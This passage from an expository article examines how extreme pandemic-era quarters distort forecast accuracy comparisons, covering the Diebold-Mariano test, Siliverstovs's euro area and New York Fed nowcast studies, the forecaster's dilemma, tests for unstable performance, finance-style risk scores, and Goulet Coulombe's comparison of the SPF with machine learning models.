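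Two quarters dominate that sample. If $k$ differentials are equally huge and have the same sign, the algebra above gives a statistic of about $\sqrt{k}$, ignoring covariances. The statistic is therefore about 1.4 with two such quarters, and reaching 2 requires four.

For such cases Iacone and colleagues recommend testing whether the gap between two forecasters during the crisis was unusual by earlier standards. The simplest check compares the largest differential in the crisis with the largest one before it. For the survey and the naive forecast, the largest differential was 96.8 in the crisis and 6.0 before it. With three crisis quarters out of 83, this check would give a false alarm 3.6% of the time if the series were stable. They also use a test by Donald Andrews, which compares the crisis quarters with the whole distribution of earlier differentials. In simulations of 80 periods in which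 one forecaster became much noisier in the last period only, Andrews's test detected the change in 67% of cases and the simple check in 61%. The Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy in only 3.4%, below its nominal false-alarm rate.

These checks need care. When Iacone and colleagues weighted Andrews's statistic as he recommends, using a variance estimated partly from the crisis itself, the test detected nothing unusual about 2020. Even a significant result shows only that the gap between the models was exceptional, not which model will do better in the next crisis.

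The Diebold-Mariano test can also fail in the opposite direction. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) studies errors with heavy tails, for which the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls only as fast as $x^{-\kappa}$. When $\kappa$ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the normal approximation behind the test breaks down. Squaring the errors halves $\kappa$, so errors with $\kappa = 3$ have a finite variance, but their squares have $\kappa = 1.5$ and an infinite variance.

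In simulations with $\kappa = 1.1$ and extreme differentials mostly of one sign, a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy about 70% of the time, and a larger sample did not help. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the rejection rate was 16% to 18%. When extremes of both signs were equally likely, the rate stayed fairly close to 5%. The intuition is that most samples contain too few of the rare, huge differentials that would balance the average, so the small ones look like a consistent advantage for one model. A sample of macroeconomic forecasts that stops in 2019 may well have this problem.

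Frederiksen and colleagues propose estimating the critical values by computing the statistic on many short stretches of the sample. With 1,000 observations, this lowered the false rejection rate to 8% for $\kappa = 1.5$, but only to 50% for $\kappa = 1.1$. A thousand observations is 250 years of quarterly data, so the method is of little use with only 40 quarters.

### Euro area GDP with and without 2020

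In *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, Siliverstovs (2021) shows how much this matters in practice. He forecast quarterly euro area GDP growth from the first quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020, each time just after the quarter had ended but before the official figure came out. His main model was a dynamic factor model with five monthly indicators: industrial production, industrial orders, exports within the euro area, exports outside it, and a survey of economic sentiment. He compared it with the historical mean and an AR model with two lags. He used a single data vintage, cut back to imitate what forecasters would have had at each date, so the test does not account for data revisions.

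The table gives the MSFEs. No quarter of 2020 counts as an expansion, so the scores for expansions are the same in both samples.

| Model | Expansions | Recessions to 2019 | Recessions with 2020 | All quarters to 2019 | All quarters with 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.066 | 2.146 | 24.482 | 0.474 | 5.859 |
| Factor model | 0.088 | 0.577 | 9.030 | 0.184 | 2.209 |
| AR | 0.080 | 1.959 | 75.365 | 0.449 | 17.944 |

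Over the whole sample to 2019, the factor model's mean squared forecast error was 61% lower than the historical mean's. In expansions, which made up 45 of the 56 quarters, the factor model's error was 33% higher. It ranked ahead overall because of the other 11 quarters, which account for 89% of the historical mean's total squared error.

Adding 2020 left the factor model's overall advantage almost unchanged, at 62%. But the three new quarters account for 92% of the total squared error of both models, so the advantage now depends almost entirely on those quarters.

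The AR's MSFE was 5% lower than the historical mean's up to 2019, but three times as high once 2020 is included. Most of the increase comes from one forecast. After the second-quarter collapse distorted its coefficients, the AR predicted that GDP would fall by 17.8% in the third quarter, when it actually rose by 12.7%. The squared error is about 930, or 88% of the AR's total squared error over 59 quarters. Without that quarter, the published figures imply an MSFE of about 2.2 for the AR and 3.3 for the historical mean, so the AR would still have ranked ahead even with the worst fall in GDP on record included.

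In a short policy note on the same results, Siliverstovs calls recessions a "bonanza for forecasters" who build elaborate models, and says their models' superiority over simple benchmarks is illusory. Calling it illusory seems too strong. The factor model's RMSE was 0.30 points in expansions, against 0.26 for the historical mean, and 0.76 in the recessions before 2020, against 1.46. Most users would accept slightly larger errors in expansions in exchange for errors about half as large in recessions. But the average doesn't show that the factor model's advantage came from about a fifth of the quarters, and someone who uses it in a normal year should expect nothing better than the historical mean.

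### Finding the decisive quarters

Two diagnostics show where an average comes from. The cumulative sum of squared error differences, which Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal introduced in 2008, is a running total:

$$C_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(e_{1,s}^2 - e_{2,s}^2\right)$$

A plot of the cumulative difference in squared forecast errors drifts steadily up or down if one model is consistently better, stays level if neither is, and jumps when a single quarter has a large effect. In the worked example, with A as model 1, the total falls slowly to −4.29 over 39 quarters and then jumps to 23.71. For the euro area models, Siliverstovs found jumps in the last quarter of 2008, the first of 2009, and the second and third of 2020. On a scale large enough to show those jumps, the factor model's gains in the European debt crisis of 2011 to 2013 were barely visible.

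The cumulative sum identifies the decisive quarters but does not give their effect on the relative MSFE, which is the number that papers usually report. For this Siliverstovs proposes a recursive measure. It puts the quarters in order of the absolute difference between the two squared errors, from smallest to largest, and recalculates the relative MSFE as each one is added:

$$R_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{j} e_{1,i}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{j} e_{2,i}^2} - 1$$

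In the example, A is 31% better than B after 39 quarters and 47% worse after the fortieth. Without the reordering, an early crisis would dominate every later value and hide the effect of the other quarters. Siliverstovs orders the quarters separately within expansions and recessions, with expansions first, so the line shows the score for expansions before it reaches the overall score. The factor model is 33% worse than the historical mean in expansions but 62% better overall.

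A model's recursive relative MSFE can get worse even in a quarter when the model beats the benchmark. In the first quarter of 2020, the factor model's squared error was 14.7 and that of the benchmark, the historical mean, was 16.9, a ratio of 0.87. The relative MSFE is an average of these quarterly ratios, weighted by the benchmark's squared errors. Adding this quarter raised the factor model's average because it had been much lower than 0.87 until then.

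*New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) applies the same tools to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's nowcasts of US GDP growth, which also come from a dynamic factor model. The bank published them live from 2016 and reconstructed earlier ones from old data vintages. Each quarter from 2002 to the second quarter of 2020 has 21 weekly nowcasts, the last from the week of the first official estimate. The table gives the nowcasts' MSFE relative to the historical mean's, so negative numbers favour the nowcasts.

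| Weeks before the official estimate | Expansions | All quarters to 2019 | All quarters to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +72% | +17% | −5% |
| 10 | +28% | −31% | −82% |
| 0 | −2% | −55% | −69% |

For forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the historical mean performed better when the evaluation ended in the first quarter of 2020. Adding the second quarter reversed the ranking, whichever official release of GDP was used as the outcome.

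This hardly counts as a success for the nowcasts. GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter of 2020, and nowcasts from early March gave no sign of a severe recession. Over the two quarters of 2020, the squared errors implied by the published averages sum to about 1,110 for the nowcasts and 1,250 for the historical mean. Nearly all of each total comes from the second quarter, when the nowcast was wrong by about 33 points and the historical mean by about 35. The difference between two squared errors is the gap between the errors multiplied by their sum, so with errors this large, a two-point gap outweighed 18 years in which the historical mean had done better.

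The same quarter distorts the comparison between early and late nowcasts. Up to 2019, accuracy improved as the official estimate approached and more data came in, with the MSFE falling from 5.6 to 2.17. With 2020 in the sample, the nowcasts made seven weeks before the estimate appear most accurate, with an MSFE of 3.68, compared with 6.77 for the final ones. This reversal arises because the nowcasts for that one quarter came close to −31.7% in May and then drifted away from it.

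### Excluding 2020, changing the loss or reporting both

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to leave short periods of extreme instability out of the comparison. This restores the test's ability to detect differences between models in ordinary quarters, and it suits a reader choosing a model for a normal year. But it also discards the only evidence on how the models handle a pandemic.

The choice of sample period can determine which model ranks first. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, observe that extreme observations dominate methods that use squared errors, and that many studies respond with ad hoc choices of sample period. For example, the historical mean does better than the New York nowcasts at 20 weeks if the sample ends in 2019, but worse if it ends in mid-2020. "Excluding 2020" is also ambiguous, because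 dropping that year's outcomes still leaves some very bad forecasts for 2021 that started from the data of spring 2020. Researchers who exclude quarters should at least choose them by a rule that does not depend on which model benefits.

Absolute loss avoids this choice because every quarter can stay in the sample and the extreme ones have less influence. But in the worked example, A's lead on absolute error has a Diebold-Mariano statistic of about −0.9, so that ranking is not significant either.

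Absolute loss also rewards a different forecast. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain, squared error suits a forecaster who reports the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error suits one who reports the median. Suppose there is a 10% chance that unemployment will rise by 10 points and a 90% chance that it will not change. The mean is a rise of 1 point and the median is no change. A forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 9, against 10 for a forecast of 0. On expected absolute error the forecast of 0 wins, with 1.0 against 1.8. Absolute loss thus favours the forecaster who ignores a one-in-ten risk of disaster. (The same choice of loss arises when a model is estimated, where the arguments are different.)

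Becker and colleagues go further and use quantiles of past absolute errors, in their case to set the width of forecast intervals. The size of the largest errors hardly affects a quantile. In the worked example, the 80% quantile is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, however large their pandemic errors are. The quantile is therefore a stable measure of accuracy in ordinary quarters, but it can't show which model does better in a crisis.

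Behind these choices is a question about how often crises happen. Let $p$ be the probability that a given quarter resembles the last one in the example. Under squared loss, B is the better model if

$$28p > 0.11(1 - p)$$

which means if such a quarter comes more often than once in 64 years. Under absolute loss the threshold is once in about five years. Leaving the quarter out amounts to setting $p$ to zero, and averaging over the sample sets it to 1 in 40. Ten years of data with one pandemic in them cannot show which value is right.

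The best practice is therefore to report scores with and without the extreme quarters, preferably under both losses. This adds only a few columns and lets readers weigh the results by how likely they think another such quarter is. Anyone who has to pick one model must still judge that likelihood, even with risk-adjusted scores, which compare a forecaster's average gain with its variability.

### Crises and the forecaster's dilemma

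One objection to giving extreme quarters less weight is that forecasts matter most in a crisis. An error of half a point in a quiet year has little effect, while a central bank that misjudges a collapse may do lasting damage. On this view, 2020 deserves the heavy weight it gets under squared loss, and a method that reduces that weight measures the wrong thing.

This is a strong reason not to simply delete 2020, but it doesn't justify judging forecasters mainly on their record in crises. Lerch and colleagues show the problem with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of one third, and unpredictable noise, with a variance of two thirds. The "perfect" forecaster reports the predictable part. The "extremist" reports the predictable part plus 2.5. A third forecaster, who knows nothing about the predictable part, always forecasts zero.

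| Forecaster | MSFE, all outcomes | MSFE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all outcomes, but wins on the largest 5%, even on absolute error. Very large outcomes mostly result from large noise, which nobody could predict. Among outcomes averaging about 2.1, the perfect forecast averages only 0.7, so it looks much too low, although no honest forecaster could have done better. The extremist's average of 3.2 is closer. The forecaster's dilemma is that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters benefit from always predicting one.

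Scoring forecasts separately for recessions carries the same danger, because nobody knows which quarters will be recessions until afterwards. A model that always predicts low growth will do well in those quarters. Siliverstovs guards against this by also reporting scores for expansions, where such a model does badly.

Even an average over all quarters can favour pessimistic forecasts when it contains one enormous error. Suppose that a forecaster's errors average zero over 39 quarters and that GDP growth in the fortieth is 12 points below the forecast. Lowering every forecast by half a point would have added 39 × 0.25 = 9.75 to the total squared error in the first 39 quarters and removed 144 − 132.25 = 11.75 in the last. The MSFE over the ten years would therefore be lower, without any added insight. In the euro area sample, the record rebound of the third quarter largely offsets this effect.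 The New York sample stops at the collapse, so it favours any model that tended to forecast low growth, and this alone may explain the reversal at 20 weeks.

A fair test groups cases by their forecasts. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so checking only those items will always make the forecasts look too high, even if they were as good as possible. The evaluator should instead take all the items with a forecast of about ten sales and see whether they sold ten on average. Likewise, the fall in GDP in the second quarter of 2020 does not show that the SPF panel was wrong to put the chance of a fall at 14.9%. To judge that, one needs all the quarters in which the panel gave a probability of around 15%. If those probabilities were accurate, GDP should have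 fallen in about one in seven of those quarters. There have been far too few disasters on the scale of 2020 to test forecasts of them this way.

Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to put special weight on extremes when scoring point forecasts. For density forecasts there is one. The CRPS adds up a forecast's squared errors in probability over all possible thresholds $z$, and the evaluator can give more weight to the thresholds that matter:

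$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

For example, $w(z)$ might be 1 for GDP growth below −2% and 0 elsewhere. The score then depends only on the probabilities that a forecaster gave to severe falls, but it includes every quarter, even those without a severe fall. Forecasters who always predict a collapse therefore score badly in every quiet quarter, and those who rule one out score very badly when it happens.

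## Who led before the pandemic and who led after it

The ranking of forecasters changed after 2019, even with 2020 left out. The clearest case is US inflation one quarter ahead. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compared eleven forecasters with an AR. The SPF had the lowest RMSE of the eleven in 2007 to 2019 and the highest in 2021 to 2025. Economists have several tests for whether such a change is more than luck.

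### Tests for unstable performance

The Diebold-Mariano test uses the average loss differential over the whole sample, so it can miss a reversal. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.15 per quarter for 50 quarters and then loses by 0.15 per quarter for the next 50, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each average. The overall average is zero, and so is the test statistic. For the first 50 quarters alone, however, the statistic is

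$$\frac{0.15}{0.3/\sqrt{50}} = 3.5$$

and for the last 50 it is −3.5.

Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, built a test on this idea. Their fluctuation test computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic in a window of $m$ quarters, moves the window forward one quarter at a time, and keeps the largest absolute value:

$$\max_t |F_t|, \qquad F_t = \frac{\bar d_t}{\hat\sigma_t/\sqrt{m}}$$

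Here $\bar d_t$ is the average loss differential in the window centred on quarter $t$, and $\hat\sigma_t$ is its standard deviation, adjusted for autocorrelation. The critical value is higher than 1.96 because the largest of many statistics will often exceed 1.96 by chance.

Rossi applied the fluctuation test to the pound-dollar exchange rate. From 1973 on, the MSFE was 0.0245 for a random walk and 0.0249 for a model based on the difference between British and American interest rates. The two MSFEs are not significantly different in ordinary tests. The fluctuation test shows that the interest rate model was better than the random walk in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

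A single forecaster's errors can cancel out in the same way. The SPF panel's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. A standard test for predictable errors does not detect any in these forecasts (p = 0.80), but the same test run over rolling windows does.

The fluctuation test needs only two series of losses, so it works for surveys as well as for models. The user has to choose the window length, which in Krueger's software can be from 10% to 90% of the evaluation sample. The theory assumes that a change lasts for a sizeable part of the sample. Very short windows make the false-alarm rate unreliable, and a change in the volatility of the loss differentials, as in 2020, can also distort it.

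Giacomini and Rossi proposed a one-time reversal test for a single lasting switch. As Rossi describes it, the test tries each date in turn, except those in the first and last 15% of the sample. With data from 2000 to 2021, the latest date it can consider is the middle of 2018, so it could not date a reversal to the pandemic. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard structural break tests to the average loss differential instead.

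A forecaster can also keep its rank while becoming much less accurate, if its rivals get worse too. To detect this, Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, compare a model with its own past. They define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. The test uses the "surprise loss",

$$SL_{t+h} = L(e_{t+h}) - \bar L_t$$

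where $\bar L_t$ is the model's average loss over the data used to estimate it. If a model's squared errors averaged 0.25 in the estimation sample and it then misses by 0.8, the surprise loss is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a large positive value indicates a breakdown.

The breakdown test needs the model's in-sample errors, so nobody can apply it to the SPF. A model with many coefficients tends to have positive surprise losses even in a stable economy, because it has fitted some of the noise in its estimation sample. The test also can't identify the cause of a breakdown, because larger shocks and changed coefficients both raise the surprise losses. One enormous error leaves the statistic near 1, as it does with the Diebold-Mariano test.

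### Scores borrowed from finance

The years since the pandemic are too few for any of these tests to work well. Goulet Coulombe instead describes how reliably each forecaster beat the benchmark, using measures that investors apply to the returns on a portfolio. His "return" is the benchmark's loss minus the forecaster's loss in the same quarter, $r_t = L^B_t - L^M_t$, so it is positive when the forecaster wins. Three of his scores are

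$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t \min(r_t,0)^2}}, \qquad \text{Omega} = \frac{\sum_t \max(r_t,0)}{\sum_t |\min(r_t,0)|}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average return and $s_r$ its standard deviation. The Sharpe ratio treats unusually large wins and losses alike as risk, while the Sortino ratio counts only the losses. The Omega ratio is total gains divided by total losses. A fourth score, maximum drawdown, is the largest fall in the running total of returns from an earlier peak.

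The table compares two forecasters with the same average return over four quarters.

| Returns | Average | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 5, −1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.67 | 3 |

The two forecasters would have identical MSFEs. But the second forecaster's average depends on one quarter, and it did worse than the benchmark in all the others. Every score in the table reflects this.

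The Sharpe ratio is a rescaled Diebold-Mariano statistic. When the returns are uncorrelated, the variance estimate $\hat S$ in that statistic is just $s_r^2$, and

$$DM = \frac{\bar r}{s_r/\sqrt T} = \sqrt{T}\times\text{Sharpe}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{Sharpe} = \frac{DM}{\sqrt T}$$

A single extreme quarter would therefore push the Sharpe ratio towards $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. Leaving out 2020 avoids this.

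The published Sharpe ratios are about twice as large as this conversion implies. For inflation after 2020, one model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over 17 quarters, with little autocorrelation. Multiplying by $\sqrt{17}$ gives 1.24, but the published Diebold-Mariano statistic is 0.62. Goulet Coulombe probably annualised the ratios, which for quarterly data means multiplying by $\sqrt 4$. He probably did the same with the Sortino ratios, since some exceed the highest value his definition allows. The doubling doesn't affect the rankings.

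Goulet Coulombe's own addition is the Edge ratio, which compares each forecaster with the best of all the others in the same quarter. If $L^*_t$ is the lowest loss among the others and there are $N$ forecasters, then

$$\text{Edge} = (N-1)\,\frac{\sum_t \max(L^*_t - L^M_t,\, 0)}{\sum_t \max(L^M_t - L^*_t,\, 0)}$$

The numerator grows only in quarters when the forecaster beats all the others. The factor $N-1$ makes the ratio about 1 when all forecasters are equally good. A forecaster that came second in every quarter would have an Edge ratio of zero, even though most users would value its forecasts.

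### Twelve forecasters in two periods

Goulet Coulombe forecast US GDP growth, unemployment, consumer price inflation and growth in housing starts one, two and four quarters ahead. He compared a benchmark AR with four lags with eleven alternatives: the SPF median, a factor model, ridge regression (a linear model with shrinkage) and eight machine learning models. One of the eight, TabPFN, was pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets, so it cannot have memorised the outcomes. Another, the hemisphere neural network, was used only for inflation. Goulet Coulombe designed that network and the two "LGB+" models, which combine decision trees with linear terms.

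He re-estimated the models every two years on an expanding sample that begins in 1961. The first evaluation window runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The second begins in 2021 for inflation and housing starts and in 2022 for GDP and unemployment, and ends in the first quarter of 2025. These dates come from the paper's results; its text gives 2021 to mid-2024. He does not mention using only the data available at the time of each forecast. If he used revised data, the models had an advantage over the SPF panel.

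The table gives each forecaster's RMSE one quarter ahead, divided by the AR's. Values below 1 beat the AR.

| Forecaster | GDP, before | GDP, after | Unemp., before | Unemp., after | Inflation, before | Inflation, after | Housing, before | Housing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 1.59 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Factor model | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.89 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.42 |
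| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM | 1.02 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.06 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| LGB+ | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| LGB+, alternating | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
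| Neural network | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Hemisphere network | – | – | – | – | 0.89 | 0.96 | – | – |
| TabPFN | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The ranking before the pandemic was a poor predictor of the ranking after it. The rank correlation between the two periods is about 0.3 for GDP, 0.2 for both unemployment and inflation, and 0.6 for housing starts.

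The inflation ranking changed mostly because the SPF fell from first to last and kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of ridge regression, rose from eighth to first. The other nine forecasters kept nearly the same order.

The SPF's MSFE for inflation was 25% lower than the AR's before the pandemic and about 2.5 times the AR's after it. The SPF was less accurate than the AR in almost every quarter of the inflation surge, and its maximum drawdown was about 33 times the AR's average squared error.

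The AR succeeded because its estimation sample included the 1970s. Inflation was high and stayed high in that decade, so the model's estimate of persistence was high. Suppose inflation averages 2% in normal times and has just reached 8%. A one-lag AR with $\phi = 0.9$ forecasts 7.4% for the next quarter, while one with $\phi = 0.3$ forecasts 3.8%. If inflation stays at 8%, the first misses by 0.6 points and the second by 4.2. A model estimated only on the three decades before 2020 would probably have had the weaker persistence. The SPF panel, too, kept expecting inflation to fall back. Old data usually make forecasts worse after a structural break, but they helped here because these years resembled the 1970s more than the 2010s.

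Goulet Coulombe writes that the hemisphere network was the only model that still beat the AR on inflation after 2020, but in his results kernel ridge regression also beat the AR, by slightly more than the network did. Kernel ridge regression also beat the AR at longer horizons, with an RMSE 30% lower two quarters ahead and 24% lower four quarters ahead. The hemisphere network's advantage was smaller at two quarters, and at four quarters its RMSE was 24% higher than the AR's. But kernel ridge regression would have been a dangerous choice as an all-purpose model, since its RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead was three times the AR's.

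Even before 2020, the SPF's RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead was 7% higher than the AR's. Its mean absolute error was 5% lower, so a few large misses account for the higher RMSE. LGB+ was far ahead at this horizon. At four quarters ahead, TabPFN led, with an RMSE 28% below the AR's and an Edge ratio of 4.45. Random forest's RMSE at that horizon was only 10% below the AR's, about the same as the neural network's, but its Sortino ratio was 4.8, against the network's 0.5, because its losses to the AR were much smaller.

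From 2022, LGB+ did worse than the AR on unemployment at every horizon. Only TabPFN beat the AR one quarter ahead, and only the SPF beat it two quarters ahead. Four quarters ahead, the SPF had the lowest RMSE, 51% below the AR's. Goulet Coulombe does not explain this reversal. One possible reason is that unemployment had recovered much faster than in the earlier recessions the machine learning models were trained on.

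Before the pandemic, the SPF's GDP forecasts looked better after adjusting for risk. One quarter ahead, the SPF and the neural network had nearly the same RMSE, but the SPF's Sortino ratio was 1.80 and the network's was 1.09. Kernel ridge regression had a higher ratio than both, at 2.85. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN's RMSE was 8% below the AR's and the SPF's was 7% below, but only the SPF's advantage was statistically significant. Its Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.57, compared with 1.22 for TabPFN.

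In the later window, only ridge regression beat the AR on GDP one or two quarters ahead. Four quarters ahead, every forecaster except the factor model beat the AR, most by a wide margin. TabPFN's RMSE was 46% lower than the AR's, but its mean absolute error was only 21% lower, so a few very bad AR forecasts probably account for much of the RMSE gap. Although the scores leave out 2020, an AR with four lags that forecasts early 2022 from early 2021 still has GDP figures from 2020 among its inputs.

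For housing starts, hardly any forecast beat the AR before the pandemic. In the later window, the alternating version of LGB+ and the SPF both had an RMSE about 16% below the AR's one quarter ahead. The SPF had smaller losses along the way, with a Sortino ratio of 2.13 against 0.95 for LGB+. The SPF's advantage over the AR almost disappeared at two quarters, and at four quarters its MSFE was 31% higher than the AR's.

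Goulet Coulombe concludes that the SPF is hard to beat because it rarely fails badly, even when it is not the most accurate. His GDP results from before the pandemic support this, but his inflation results from after it do not. The survey's inflation forecasts were badly wrong for many quarters in a row, when central banks most needed good ones.

He also applied the scores across forecasting problems instead of quarters, using results from earlier work with colleagues on five US series, two horizons and two evaluation windows, one ending in 2019 and the other in 2022. The hemisphere network and BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many decision trees, had average RMSEs 12% and 11% below the AR's, with identical Sortino ratios. But for density forecasts, the network's log scores were on average 17% better than those of an AR with stochastic volatility, while BART's were 48% worse. A model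 with reliable point forecasts can therefore still give far too little probability to what happens, though the exact log-score percentages mean little because changing a variable's units adds a constant to every log score.

In the same data, an ordinary neural network slightly led the hemisphere network at forecasting GDP four quarters ahead when the window ended in 2019, with a relative RMSE of 0.88 against 0.90. Extending the window to 2022, still without 2020, raised the ordinary network's relative RMSE to 1.46 and lowered the hemisphere network's to 0.85.

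Risk adjustment does not always change which methods rank best. Goulet Coulombe also examined 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, where the methods with the best average accuracy mostly had the best risk-adjusted scores too.

### Individual forecasters in calm and turbulent times

A survey median can hide changes of order among the people behind it. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, followed individual members of the ECB's survey from 1999 to 2018, looking at their forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and unemployment. For each forecaster $j$ with at least 50 forecasts of a variable, they estimated

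$$a_{j,t} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \bar a_t + \varepsilon_{j,t}$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the forecaster's absolute error and $\bar a_t$ is the panel's average absolute error in the same survey. A high $\bar a_t$ means that the period was hard to forecast. If everyone were equally good, every $\alpha_j$ would be 0 and every $\beta_j$ would be 1.

Suppose one forecaster has $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 1.2$, and another has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$. When the average error is 0.25 points, the first misses by 0.2 and the second by 0.3. When it is 2 points, the first misses by 2.3 and the second by 1.7.

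Most forecasters in the panel resembled one of these two. Few were better than average in all conditions or worse than average in all conditions. Rich and Tracy used the estimates to rank 33 forecasters of one-year-ahead GDP growth at different levels of forecasting difficulty. The forecaster who ranked first in the calmest conditions ranked 25th in the most turbulent, and the one who ranked first in the most turbulent conditions ranked 29th in the calmest. Only three of the top ten in the calmest conditions were still in the top ten when forecasting was hardest.

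Estimation error exaggerates this pattern somewhat. When chance makes an estimated slope too high, it tends to make the intercept too low, so some forecasters look like specialists in calm periods when they aren't. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Rich and Tracy reject the hypothesis that forecasters perform equally well for every variable and horizon except point forecasts of inflation one year ahead. Forecasters also tended to fall into the same group for different variables, particularly in their density forecasts.

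Rich and Tracy checked whether the more accurate forecasters had better private information. If they did, the forecasters who departed furthest from the consensus should have done best, but those forecasters mostly did worse. The two groups may use different models or care about different kinds of error, though Rich and Tracy did not establish whether this is the case.

Rich and Tracy's outcome data end in the third quarter of 2019, so we cannot use them to tell who forecast best in the pandemic. If the pattern carried over, the best individual forecasters of the 2010s were a poor choice for 2020. Switching to those who do best in turbulent periods would have required knowing in advance that turbulence was coming. Rich and Tracy suggest this is one reason elaborate weighted averages of forecasts rarely beat a simple average.

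### How much the later rankings can bear

Goulet Coulombe's later window has 13 quarters for GDP and unemployment and 17 for inflation and housing starts, and he describes the results for it as suggestive. The effective sample is smaller still, because forecasters tend to win or lose for several quarters in a row. The SPF's returns on inflation one quarter ahead had a correlation of 0.82 from one quarter to the next. If they followed a one-lag autoregression, the 17 quarters carry about as much information about the average as

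$$17 \times \frac{1-0.82}{1+0.82} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. This is why the survey's MSFE could be two and a half times the AR's without the difference being significant.

Across GDP, unemployment and inflation, the study makes 93 comparisons with the AR in each window. Before the pandemic, forecasters beat the AR significantly in six of them, and the SPF accounted for three of the six. With so many comparisons, two or three of these wins could be luck. In the later window, no forecaster beat the AR significantly. The table of RMSEs is therefore better evidence that the pre-pandemic ranking did not last than that a new one replaced it.

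The scores also depend on the benchmark. After 2020, the AR happened to forecast inflation very well at short horizons and GDP very badly a year ahead, so most forecasters look poor on the first task and excellent on the second. If the SPF were the benchmark for inflation one quarter ahead, the AR and all ten other forecasters would have positive average returns over the same 17 quarters. Changing the benchmark does not affect the RMSE ranking, but it can reorder the Sharpe, Sortino and Omega ratios because it changes which quarters count as losses.

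A model's Edge ratio depends on which other models are in the pool. The hemisphere network had by far the highest Edge ratio for inflation one quarter ahead after 2020, at 1.83. If it were removed from the pool, the second-best model in each quarter it won would become the winner, and those models' Edge ratios would rise even though their forecasts had not changed.

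## How extreme data distort a model's estimates and its next forecasts

Forecasters usually re-estimate their models as new data arrive, so the extreme months of 2020 affected the models themselves as well as their measured accuracy. Those months shifted the coefficients, changed the estimated size of future shocks, and gave the next forecasts an extreme starting point. Preventing one of these problems does not necessarily prevent the other two.

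### The coefficients

Suppose that a modeller fits a one-lag AR without a constant to 100 ordinary pairs of monthly growth rates, each pair being one month's value and the next month's. The values have a variance of 1, and the least squares slope is 50/100 = 0.5. Then one month brings a fall of 20 and the next a rise of 15. With this pair added, the slope is

$$\hat\phi = \frac{50 + (-20)(15)}{100 + (-20)^2} = \frac{-250}{500} = -0.5$$

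Least squares weights each pair by the square of its first value, so this pair counts as much as 400 ordinary ones. The old slope would have given a forecast of −10, a miss of 25, while the new one gives +10, a miss of 5. The new slope fits the 100 ordinary months much worse, raising their sum of squared errors from 75 to 175, but it lowers the total over all 101 pairs from 700 to 200.

A forecaster would not detect the distortion from the usual standard error, which falls from 0.087 to 0.063 because a very large first value makes the slope look precisely estimated.

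An extreme value does no harm if the economy then responds to it in the usual way. If the fall of 20 had led to a fall of 10, the slope would have stayed at 0.5 and the estimate would have become more precise. If the next value had instead been zero, the slope would have dropped to 0.1.

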